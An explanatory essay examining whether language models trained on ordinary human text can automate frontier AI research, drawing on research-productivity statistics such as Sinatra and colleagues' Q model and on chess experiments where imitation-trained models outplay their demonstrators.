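# Whether AI trained on typical human output can automate frontier research

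## Why training on typical human output might limit AI research

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, and the companies that build the models now also use them for AI research. *Automated AI research* would take this use to its full extent, with AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to running and interpreting experiments.

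In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are concerned that automating AI research could cause an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that would compress years of progress into months or less. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. They estimate that if AI systems matched experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

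The word "top" matters a lot in that estimate because top researchers wrote very little of the text that language models first learn from.

### The argument in four premises

1. Most of the valuable results in research come from a small number of people.
2. Language models learn from text that mostly other, more ordinary people wrote.
3. A model that learns this way therefore reaches ordinary research ability and not much more.
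4. Ordinary research ability, even in large quantities, does not automate research at the frontier.

People rarely state all four together, and those who hold one of them often reject another.

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, estimates that science has one or two paradigm shifts a year and says they account for "the lion's share" of progress, while the rest is "mostly noise". This is a strong form of the first premise. Wolf also argues for something close to the fourth, partly from the experience of being a straight-A student who discovered, on starting a PhD, that doing well at school had been no preparation for having ideas. Wolf thinks that Newton and Einstein were not scaled-up good students, and that current methods produce good students. Fortune (2025) reported Wolf making the same point that June. But Wolf attributes the problem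 to developers wanting obedient assistants and testing them on questions with known answers, not to the ordinariness of the people who wrote the training text, so a different incentive might fix it.

The clearest advocates of the third premise are Silver and Sutton, two researchers known for their work on learning by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that imitating people reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level" but likely cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They mean imitation "in isolation", and they expect AI to become superhuman soon by other means, so they reject the argument's conclusion.

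The argument that training on human text will keep AI from automating frontier research has to assume that such training limits models to ordinary ability. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, tries to refute a common version in which the limit is the *smartest* author in the training text. But a model that reached that higher limit in every field could automate frontier research.

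If ordinary researchers do fall short, much of what they lack is probably *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. Reading might be able to teach this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that models can judge research ideas better than human experts, because a person builds this intuition over a career while a model can take in countless papers and their results.

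Having many researchers might also make up for their ordinary ability. A million of them can try a huge number of ideas and keep what works, provided that the results are quick and easy to check. When each trial takes weeks of computing, someone has to choose well which ideas to test, and adding researchers helps much less.

### How a language model learns and produces text

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss. This task is called *next-token prediction*. Developers repeat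 it over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training.

Training on typical human output is a form of *imitation learning*, which means training a system to reproduce what demonstrators did, without a separate measure of success. The demonstrators here are the people who wrote the text, and nothing in the procedure measures whether what they wrote is true or clever.

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a smaller set of example conversations and worked solutions, many written by paid experts. The model is still imitating people, but a more select group, which already weakens the second premise a little.

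In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, whether or not any demonstrator showed it. Silver and Sutton expect a hard ceiling when human raters score the attempts before seeing any consequences, because the model cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. Rewards from a *verifier* avoid this limit. A verifier is a procedure, such as a proof checker or a timed test, that reliably determines whether a candidate answer is correct or better. Chan and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of feedback, and they call it an open question how widely the method generalizes.

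*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, objects to calling a finished model a mere predictor because the term describes the training task without specifying what kind of system the training produced.

A program produces text by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. A setting called the *sampling temperature*, *T*, controls how strongly the program favours the most probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and close to zero the program picks the first candidate almost every time.

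Sampling a language model at low temperature, which favors probable words, can produce text with fewer mistakes than the writing it was trained on. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the effect to a weight-guessing contest that Francis Galton studied in 1906. The median of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Errors in different directions cancel, which is partly how chess models have outplayed the players they learned from. Commenters on the essay objected that an error everyone shares does not cancel, and that an improbable word may be a good idea rather than a mistake. Both objections apply to research, because the step that matters is often one that most people in the field would not have taken.

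### Three meanings of "typical"

A model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, so the opening pages of a careful physics paper shift them towards what careful physics papers contain. The model therefore does not learn to produce only "typical human output" in the sense of average text, such as a middling forum post or a routine paper.

"Typical human output" might also mean the whole range of human writing, including the best. In that sense, the training data are far from mediocre, since they include Einstein's 1905 papers and a century of textbooks explaining them.

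The argument depends on a claim about the ability of the people who wrote the texts, but texts record that ability imperfectly. A published paper describes the experiment that worked, but usually omits the abandoned ones and the hunch that led the researcher to choose that problem over others. A model could therefore learn to write like an excellent researcher without learning to choose problems as well as one. The main reply to the argument starts from the fact that a text can also contain more than its author understood.

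### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model which learns to predict people need not stop at their level. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote it got 8,633 by multiplying 89 and 97. Predicting what follows "8,633" requires factoring it, which is harder than multiplying, and no known method can factor the product of two large primes in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Predicting text is a different task from writing it, and the writer's skill does not limit how much skill prediction can use.

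The same applies to tables of experimental results in research. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) describes a simple text classifier with an error score of 0.432. An AI model proposed averaging its predictions with those of a second classifier, which reduced the error to 0.361. Copying that result into a table takes no insight, but a language model trained on the table must assign probabilities to the digits before seeing them. If it can predict only that the error fell, it spreads its probability over about 430 values, and its loss is about 6.1. If it can also predict roughly how much averaging helps, it might narrow the range to 40 values and cut the loss to 3.7. Gradient descent strengthens whatever reduced the loss. The ability of the person who typed the table doesn't affect this, because the number came from the experiment.

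Much of what people write is harder to predict than to write down. AGI Friday gives the example of doctors recording the course of a new disease that they do not understand. They note that the patient keeps bats, has a cough and later runs a fever. They only have to pay attention to record the fever, but predicting it would take something like a theory of the disease. The same applies to human mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that an actress who plays a careless person well has to know which errors that person would make, but need not be careless herself.

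Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters reasonably objected to the comparison, since people also face tasks that nobody performs perfectly. The reply doesn't need the comparison, only that the loss can keep falling after a model reaches human level, which the critics mostly grant. A better predictor still does better on whatever reasoning can settle, even though part of every result is chance and no amount of thought would reveal a bacterium nobody has yet found.

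### What the reply leaves open

The reply shows that pre-training rewards abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the training text, but not that it produces them, as some of the reply's defenders acknowledge. For example, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims only that prediction is enough "in principle" and treats whether present methods are adequate as a separate question.

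Learning to predict research papers may not teach a model to do research. Digits in results tables are a tiny part of all text, so a model can lower its average loss more easily by improving its predictions of other text. Papers also tend to state their main result in the abstract, so a model can copy the number instead of working it out. And a model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, although the author may have spent days on the sentence. Yudkowsky mentions this limit to show how demanding the task is, but it is just as good a reason to expect models to fail at it.

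The companion page offers a thought experiment about Tycho Brahe, the astronomer who recorded the positions of Mars in the late 1500s without finding the law behind them. A model that had to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it worked out how planets move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a small model on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search never produced Newton's law, so the model had not needed the law to predict orbits accurately. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical,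 and in three of them the force did not depend on distance.

The failure depends on details of the design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a similar model positions as continuous numbers, whereas Vafa and colleagues had sorted them into 7,000 unrelated bins per coordinate. Liu and colleagues also added noise during training so that small errors did not accumulate. The model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its view to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force, as in Newton's account. So the training objective permitted several solutions, and modest design choices determined which one the model learned. But Liu and colleagues tried a short view because they already knew that Newtonian motion depends only on the immediate past, which a discoverer would not know.

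Tests on real experiments also show that models fall short of the predictive accuracy the objective rewards. *SciPredict* (2026) is a set of 405 questions about the outcomes of recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. Models answered 14 to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought unpredictable to about 80% on those they thought predictable, whereas the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. Outcomes in machine learning seem easier to predict. The best model that Bansal and colleagues tested in October 2026 predicted the direction of a change correctly for 82% of ideas, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual outcomes. Such predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first, but they do not replace running them.

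### Evidence for and against each premise

Records of publications, citations and prizes can show how unevenly *credit* for research is distributed. The claim that a few people produce most of the value also requires that others would not have reached the same results a year or two later. Frequent simultaneous discovery would weaken that claim.

Training data is shifting away from ordinary people's text. Developers already rely heavily on synthetic data and on models' own attempts at tasks, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain the present rate of progress past 2028. The larger the share of this other data becomes, the less accurate the second premise, that models learn mainly from ordinary people's text, will be.

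The inference that training on ordinary text produces only ordinary ability would be wrong if a model trained purely by imitation outperformed all of its demonstrators at something that matters in research. Wolf suggests also testing whether a model generates the questions that led to a recent discovery when that discovery is kept out of its training. Success through reinforcement learning would not refute the claim about imitation, but it would make the claim much less important, at least in fields that have a verifier.

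The natural evidence on the last premise is the pace of discovery. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found a clear speed-up in mathematics and in the finding of software vulnerabilities, but none in the efficiency of algorithms across seven well-documented problems. By August 2026, language models had contributed to the records on two of those seven, training a small language model (nanoGPT) and training an image classifier (CIFAR-10), but the rate of improvement had not clearly changed on either. A faster pace does not by itself show which premise is wrong, since it could come from great numbers of models of ordinary ability or from models that are no longer ordinary. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many attempts a result took, who chose the problem, and whether a machine could check the answer.

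## How unequally scientists contribute

The evidence for the first premise, that a small number of people produce most of the valuable results, is a long record of paper and citation counts. These counts are also relevant to the fourth premise because they can be used to estimate roughly how many ordinary attempts would match the best work of one exceptional researcher.

### Shockley's laboratories

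In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, published *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*. He counted the publications of staff at several large laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they can talk or run a mile.

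Shockley's explanation was that publishing takes eight abilities. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper and persist through the revisions. Being hopeless at any one of these can mean publishing nothing, so Shockley treated output as the product of all eight. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at two of them is then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as productive. The same advantage at four makes them about 5 times as productive, and at all eight about 26 times. A fifty-fold gap requires an advantage of about 63% at each of the eight. If the abilities were added instead of multiplied, being 50% better at everything would make a researcher only 50% more productive.

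The list is plausible, but the data are also consistent with others. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) used Shockley's figures for Los Alamos, where 161 researchers had published 258 papers in four years and more than a third of them had published nothing. Zener multiplied only three factors, each equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum, and the resulting curve fitted the counts closely. On that curve, the most productive tenth of researchers write about 38% of the papers. Three factors also matched what Zener had told students for years, that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour. But if each factor were assumed to vary less, more factors would be needed to fit the data.

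Shockley later turned to eugenics, and the commentary *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* traces those views to his 1957 paper. The publication counts do not support them, because a helpful supervisor, good equipment and freedom from other duties would multiply in the same way as personal abilities, and the counts do not show which was responsible.

### Lognormal or power law

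The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The product of many independent factors therefore tends towards a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. The publication rates Shockley studied were roughly lognormal.

Others have described scientific output with a power law. Lotka's law, the best-known example, holds that the number of authors with *n* papers falls as 1/*n*², so for every hundred authors with one paper there is about one with ten. Both curves are *heavy-tailed distributions*, in which a few very large values account for much of the total, but they differ at the extreme. Suppose that both put one scientist in ten above some level of output, and one in a hundred above three times that level. They then make different predictions about rarer people:

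| Share of scientists above the level | Level, if lognormal | Level, if power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 39 | 243 |

Under a power law, a one-in-100 scientist contributes three times as much as a one-in-10 scientist, and each further tenfold step in rarity triples the contribution again, as long as the law holds. Under a lognormal distribution, the multiplier shrinks at every step, so the very best scientists are less far ahead of the excellent ones. A laboratory of 161 people has one or two members in the top 1%, far too few to tell which distribution fits.

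Even large citation datasets don't settle whether citations follow a lognormal or a power law. Citations to physics papers as a whole fit a lognormal well, but *Counting Highly Cited Papers for University Research Assessment* (Rodríguez-Navarro, 2012) describes the top 1% of the citation distribution as a power law. A good fit to most papers is weak evidence of a good fit to the top 1%, which is where we find *tail-level research*, the kind that only the best few researchers in a field produce.

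### Ability times luck

Counting publications gives every paper equal weight. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues instead counted the citations each paper received in the ten years after it appeared. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they publish so many of their papers then. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts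 among each physicist's own papers, the timing of the most cited paper looked the same. The rule also held in six other fields, including biology and economics.

If the order is random, perhaps all scientists draw from the same pool and differ only in how many papers they write. Sinatra and colleagues tried that model and rejected it. It gave the wrong relation between the number of papers and the success of the best one, and it could not explain why the authors of very highly cited papers also do well with their other papers. So they added one number for each scientist:

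impact of a paper = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the potential of the project, which every scientist draws at random from the same distribution, and *Q* is the factor by which a particular scientist raises or lowers it. The estimate of *Q* is the average logarithm of a scientist's citation counts minus the average logarithm of *p*, converted back from a logarithm. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. One lucky success barely changes the estimate, because it averages over all of a scientist's papers. *Q* is also stable over a career. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, chance could explain the difference between *Q* in the first and second halves of the career for 95% of them.

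In the model, research taste is part of *Q* rather than the luck term *p*, because a scientist who consistently chooses better problems gets more citations on average. *Q* also includes technical skill, a famous employer and anything else that raises citations across all of a person's papers.

The fitted variances of the logarithms are 0.21 for *Q* and 0.93 for *p*. The two are independent, so their variances add up to 1.14, and *Q* accounts for only about 18% of the variation between single papers. Luck averages out over a career. The median physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers, and the variance of an average of 28 draws of log *p* is 0.93/28, or about 0.03. *Q* then accounts for about 86% of the variation between scientists' averages. A whole career is therefore much stronger evidence of a scientist's ability than a single paper is.

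### How many ordinary attempts equal one exceptional researcher

Sinatra and colleagues report enough data to calculate how many papers a median scientist would need to match an exceptional one, though they don't address the question themselves.

1. The standard deviation of log *Q* is √0.21, or 0.458. A scientist three standard deviations above the median, about one in 740, therefore has a *Q* that is *e*^(3 × 0.458) = 3.95 times the median. The physicist with a *Q* of 9.99 is almost exactly at this level.
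2. Suppose this scientist writes 28 papers. The best of 28 draws has an even chance of exceeding a level that a single draw exceeds about once in 41 tries. That level is 6.7 times the median *p*.
3. A median scientist has to make up for the lower *Q* with luck, and needs a *p* that is 6.7 × 3.95 = 26 times the median. A single draw exceeds that about once in 2,900 tries.
4. An even chance of getting at least one such draw takes about 2,020 papers, 72 times as many as the exceptional scientist wrote.

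The answer depends strongly on how exceptional the scientist is:

| Standard deviations above the median in log *Q* | How rare | Multiplier | Papers a median scientist needs to match the best of 28 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.6 | 95 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2.5 | 395 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 4.0 | 2,020 | 72 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 6.3 | 12,700 | 450 |

This is compatible with Sinatra and colleagues' conclusion that productivity alone adds little to the chance of a very high-impact paper, because they were considering the numbers of papers that people actually write. In their model, a physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the best of them to reach 30 citations on average, and doubling that output adds only about seven citations. For a median scientist, going from 28 papers to 56 raises the citation count of the typical best paper by about 31%, and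 each further doubling adds a little less. Matching the exceptional scientist takes just over six doublings. No physicist can write that many papers, but a company able to run millions of AI researchers could produce them if each attempt were cheap.

The estimate of 2,020 also assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one AI model share their training, so they are likely to have similar ideas and overlook the same things. If half of the variance in log *p* is common to all of a model's attempts, and this common half is average, repetition helps only with the other half. The number of papers needed would then rise from about 2,000 to almost 900,000.

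Someone also has to recognize the best paper. A field can read all 28 papers by one physicist and wait to see which prove important, but a laboratory deciding which of 2,020 results to build on now can't wait ten years for citation counts. If a reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of eventual impact, there would have to be about 63,000 papers to choose from before the top-scoring one typically matched the exceptional scientist's best. At a correlation of 0.5, it would take more than 100 billion. Where a verifier exists, it removes most of this difficulty.

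Writing more papers would be more effective if luck, *p*, produced enormous successes more often than the lognormal implies. If *p* followed a power law in which the chance of exceeding a level falls with the square of that level, making up for a factor of 3.95 would take only 3.95², or about 16, times as many papers, which is roughly 440 instead of 2,020.

However, the median scientist in this sample is far from typical, because the sample includes only physicists who kept publishing for at least 20 years and excludes the many who left early. An AI system at the level of an average doctoral student would probably start from a lower *Q* and need more attempts. In the model, luck also has no upper limit, so even the weakest scientist eventually writes a great paper. But if some discoveries need an insight that ordinary researchers never have, those researchers won't make them however many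 papers they write.

### Whether citations and pay exaggerate the differences

All of these figures rely on citations as a measure of a paper's worth. Citations might instead reflect *cumulative advantage*, in which early success brings attention, money and good students, and these bring further success. Two scientists of nearly equal ability could then end up with very different records. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect.

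The blog Nintil reviews several studies of the effect of prestige, most of which found a small one. Azoulay and colleagues studied biomedical scientists appointed as investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious and well-funded position. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about three citations each, but the gain shrank to about one after ten years, and older papers gained nothing. Li and colleagues found that Nobel laureates' average citations per paper fell by about 11% after the prize and later recovered. Bol and colleagues found a larger effect on careers in the Netherlands. Young researchers who won an early grant were twice as likely to become full professors as those who did not, but candidates just above and just below the cutoff did not differ in citations.

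The random-impact rule is further evidence against a strong effect within careers. If reputation steadily attracted citations, a scientist's later papers should do better than the earlier ones, but they don't after accounting for how many papers the scientist writes. An advantage present from the start, however, would not produce this trend. Among American Nobel laureates up to the early 1970s, 80% earned their doctorates at just nine universities. Those universities may have selected the ablest students, trained them better or given them better connections, and *Q* would include all three. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know where the differences in *Q* come from.

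Credit also concentrates among people who head laboratories. Ioannidis and colleagues, cited by Nintil, counted 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Only 1% published every year, but they accounted for 87% of all papers with more than 1,000 citations. Many people who publish every year head a laboratory and are listed as authors on most of its papers, so some of that concentration reflects the work of students and staff.

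Pay is an even less reliable guide to ability. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates annual pay at $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for the most sought-after people at leading AI companies, a ratio of about 600. By comparison, the one-in-740 physicist has only four times the median *Q*.

Epoch AI attributes much of the pay gap to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. The effect arises only when one person's work can reach a very large market and quantity is a poor substitute for quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, little more than 1% of the race time, and took most of the attention, because two slightly slower sprinters can't replace one very fast one. Pay is much more unequal among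 actors, who can reach millions of people at once, than among truck drivers.

AI research meets both conditions. Epoch AI says almost a billion people use ChatGPT, so even a slight improvement to the underlying model is worth a great deal. Laboratories also have limited *experiment compute*, the computing power available for testing research ideas. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar would learn something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers would not help much, because they would all get the same two insights.

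Other things raise top salaries too. Leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race will also pay heavily for a small edge. Epoch AI concludes that simulating a top researcher might speed up AI progress much less than one would expect from the pay gap.

The superstar effect is a good reason not to infer ability from salaries, but it also suggests that many ordinary researchers could not easily replace the top ones, because it occurs only where quantity is a poor substitute for quality. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the best researchers may be only slightly better than their colleagues and still be very hard to replace. In the *Q* model, every additional researcher brings new draws, but in Epoch AI's example the number of experiments is fixed at ten, so additional researchers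 add none.

### Whether science depends on ordinary researchers

The *Ortega hypothesis* holds that average scientists contribute substantially to progress, and that breakthroughs rest on a mass of modest work. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of astoundingly mediocre men. Ortega probably would not have accepted the hypothesis, since he thought these men could be useful only within a framework that geniuses had built. If the hypothesis is true, the first premise is doubtful, and AI systems of ordinary ability could do much of the work that scientific progress requires.

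*The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), by Jonathan and Stephen Cole, used citations to test whether physics advances through the work of many ordinary scientists. The Coles examined the references in the most cited paper by each of 84 leading physicists. About 60% of the references were to people at the top nine departments, who made up 21% of physicists, and 70% were to people with at least one award, who made up 26%. Less important papers relied on the same elite. The Coles accepted that ordinary scientists did necessary work, but argued that many other people could have done it in their place. They suggested, tentatively, that physics might train half as many new PhDs without slowing down.

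Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. In every broad field, the most cited 1% of papers referred to earlier top-1% papers more often than other papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. To check whether authors were simply citing papers that were already famous, Bornmann and colleagues reran the test using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new to be famous, and the results hardly changed.

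Both studies depend on reference lists, which omit many contributions. Physicists rarely cite the people who refined a detector over 20 years, and a paper that summarizes ten earlier ones tends to get the citations that those ten would have received. Bornmann and colleagues also note that a notable share of the references in top papers are to medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it.

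World War I provided a test that relies less on citation habits. The war cut off scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its allies, and an Allied boycott kept them apart afterward. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other side with those whose fields had relied on research from home. American biochemists, who had depended on foreign work, published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to American biologists, who had not. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination. The decline was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

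Iaria and colleagues provide the best evidence that the top 1% of research matters to everyone else's work. Although they used citations to identify that research, they measured the damage from losing access to it in papers, nominations and new scientific terms. Output fell 5 to 15 times more among scientists of above-median productivity than among the rest. This is partly because scientists who publish more have more output to lose, but access to the best papers may also be most useful to people who are already able to use them. A language model has read far more of those papers than any scientist, but on this evidence, that alone would not make it a good researcher.

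None of this shows that a field can do without its ordinary researchers, and Stephen Cole later gave up the suggestion that it could. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, followed physicists who became assistant professors between 1963 and 1975, when American universities first hired many more of them and then far fewer. The proportion whose work was later cited stayed about the same, although the additional people hired in the boom should have been worse if talent were scarce and universities could recognize it. In the 1963 to 1965 group, 45% received no citations in 11 years, so most of the value still came from a minority. But that minority grew along with the profession, and universities could not tell in advance who would belong to it.

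Hiring more people works partly because each person brings a new *Q*. With the variances that Sinatra and colleagues fitted, about 25 scientists chosen at random, each writing 28 papers, have an even chance of matching the best paper of the one-in-740 physicist. If they all had exactly the median *Q*, an even chance would take 72 scientists, because none would have an exceptionally high *Q*. Copies of a single AI model are closer to the second group. Running more copies adds new draws of *p*, but raising their *Q* requires a better model.

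## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Chess is convenient for testing whether a model trained only to imitate players can become better than them. Players on chess websites have ratings, so researchers can train a model on games by players of known strength and then rate the model on the same scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in a match, and one rated 450 points above should score about 93%.

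### Training on weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on chess games from Lichess. The first model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models learned only by predicting the next token in games written as plain text in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). Nobody gave them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

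The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, where the program almost always plays the most probable move, two of the three models were better than anyone they had learned from:

| Highest rating among the players | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 | Better than all of its players? |
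|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | about 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | similar to its players | No |

Zhang and colleagues call this *transcendence*, meaning that a model trained by imitation outperforms all of its demonstrators. The result refutes the simplest form of the third premise, that a model imitating ordinary people cannot exceed their ability. But *Transcendence*, a blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024) about the same experiment, puts the average player's rating at around 1500, so the models that learned from weak players became average players.

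The effect depended on temperature. The researchers tried settings from 0.001 to 1.5, and the models exceeded their players only at the low end. They also used Stockfish to grade the moves that the first model would make at three temperatures, in positions from 100 of its games:

| Temperature | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
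| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 40.0% |

Even at the lowest temperature, the model missed the best move about 70% of the time. The average gain in the chance of winning was only about two percentage points per move, and it came mainly from large gains in a few positions. This is consistent with the model blundering less often at critical moments and otherwise playing much as before.

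### Why the most probable move acts as a vote

Suppose a hundred players face the same position and the training data contain one move from each. The model minimizes its loss by giving every move a probability equal to the share of players who chose it. At a temperature of 1, the model draws a move with those probabilities, which is like picking one of the hundred players at random and copying their move. At a temperature near zero, it plays the move that more players chose than any other.

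Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this. Let *f*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that player *i* chooses move *y*, and let *k* players supply equal shares of the data. A perfectly trained model learns their average:

*f*(*y*) = [*f*₁(*y*) + *f*₂(*y*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*)] / *k*

If each move has some value, the model's expected value at a temperature of 1 is the average of the players' expected values, so it cannot exceed the best player's. The second theorem is that low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if always playing the most popular move does better than the best single player.

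Whether a model outplays the players it learned from depends on whether they share their mistakes. Imagine a position with one good move, which two players each find 40% of the time. When they miss it, one always plays bad move A and the other always plays bad move B. Their combined play is 40% the good move, 30% A and 30% B, so a model that always plays the most probable move is right every time. If it were trained on only one of these players, it would be wrong every time, because that player chooses the bad move 60% of the time.

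One player's games can still be enough for a model to outplay that player if the mistakes are random. In a position with 30 legal moves, a player who moves at random 90% of the time and otherwise plays the best move will choose each wrong move with a probability of 3% and the best move with a probability of 13%, so the most probable move is the best one. Choosing the most probable move doesn't remove habitual mistakes, though. If the only player in the data always brings the queen out too early, there are no other players' games to make a better move more probable.

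The theorems assume unlimited data and players who all face the same positions. In real chess, most positions after about the first 15 moves have never occurred before, so a model has to infer from similar positions how its players would have voted. The first two models evidently did this well enough to outplay the players they learned from.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players were too alike. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the moves chosen by players below 1000 varied most, those by players below 1300 varied less, and those by players below 1500 varied least. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. This explanation is plausible, although the measurement leaves out most of the middle of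 the game, where positions rarely repeat. All three models also ended up near 1500, which might be the limit for a small network that isn't shown the board.

### When the vote is right and when it is wrong

Consider two positions. In the first, 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% spread evenly over six inferior moves, with 10% each. In the second, only 2% find the best move, 70% choose the same inferior move, and the remaining 28% spread evenly over four others, with 7% each. A model that has learned these shares perfectly plays the best move this often:

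| Temperature | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.08% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first position, most players choose a wrong move, but they choose different ones, so the correct move always wins the vote. In the second position, a wrong move always wins, and adding more players of the same kind would not change the result.

The model has still learned the rare best move in the second position. At a temperature of 1, 35 samples give an even chance of producing it at least once, while at 0.5 it takes nearly 900. If a verifier can recognize the best move, sampling at an ordinary temperature and checking the results is therefore better than taking the vote. Without a verifier, the model's probabilities don't help find the move, because all five inferior moves are more probable.

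Many mistakes in research are like those in the first position. Different people make different slips in algebra, overlook different controls and misread different tables, so a model that gives the most probable answer at each step could avoid most of them. Choosing what to work on can be more like the second position. If most of a field considers an approach a dead end, the model's most probable answer will agree, even when 2% of the field has good reasons to disagree. The same voting that removes ordinary mistakes also discards rare insights like theirs. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that human experts could not devise.

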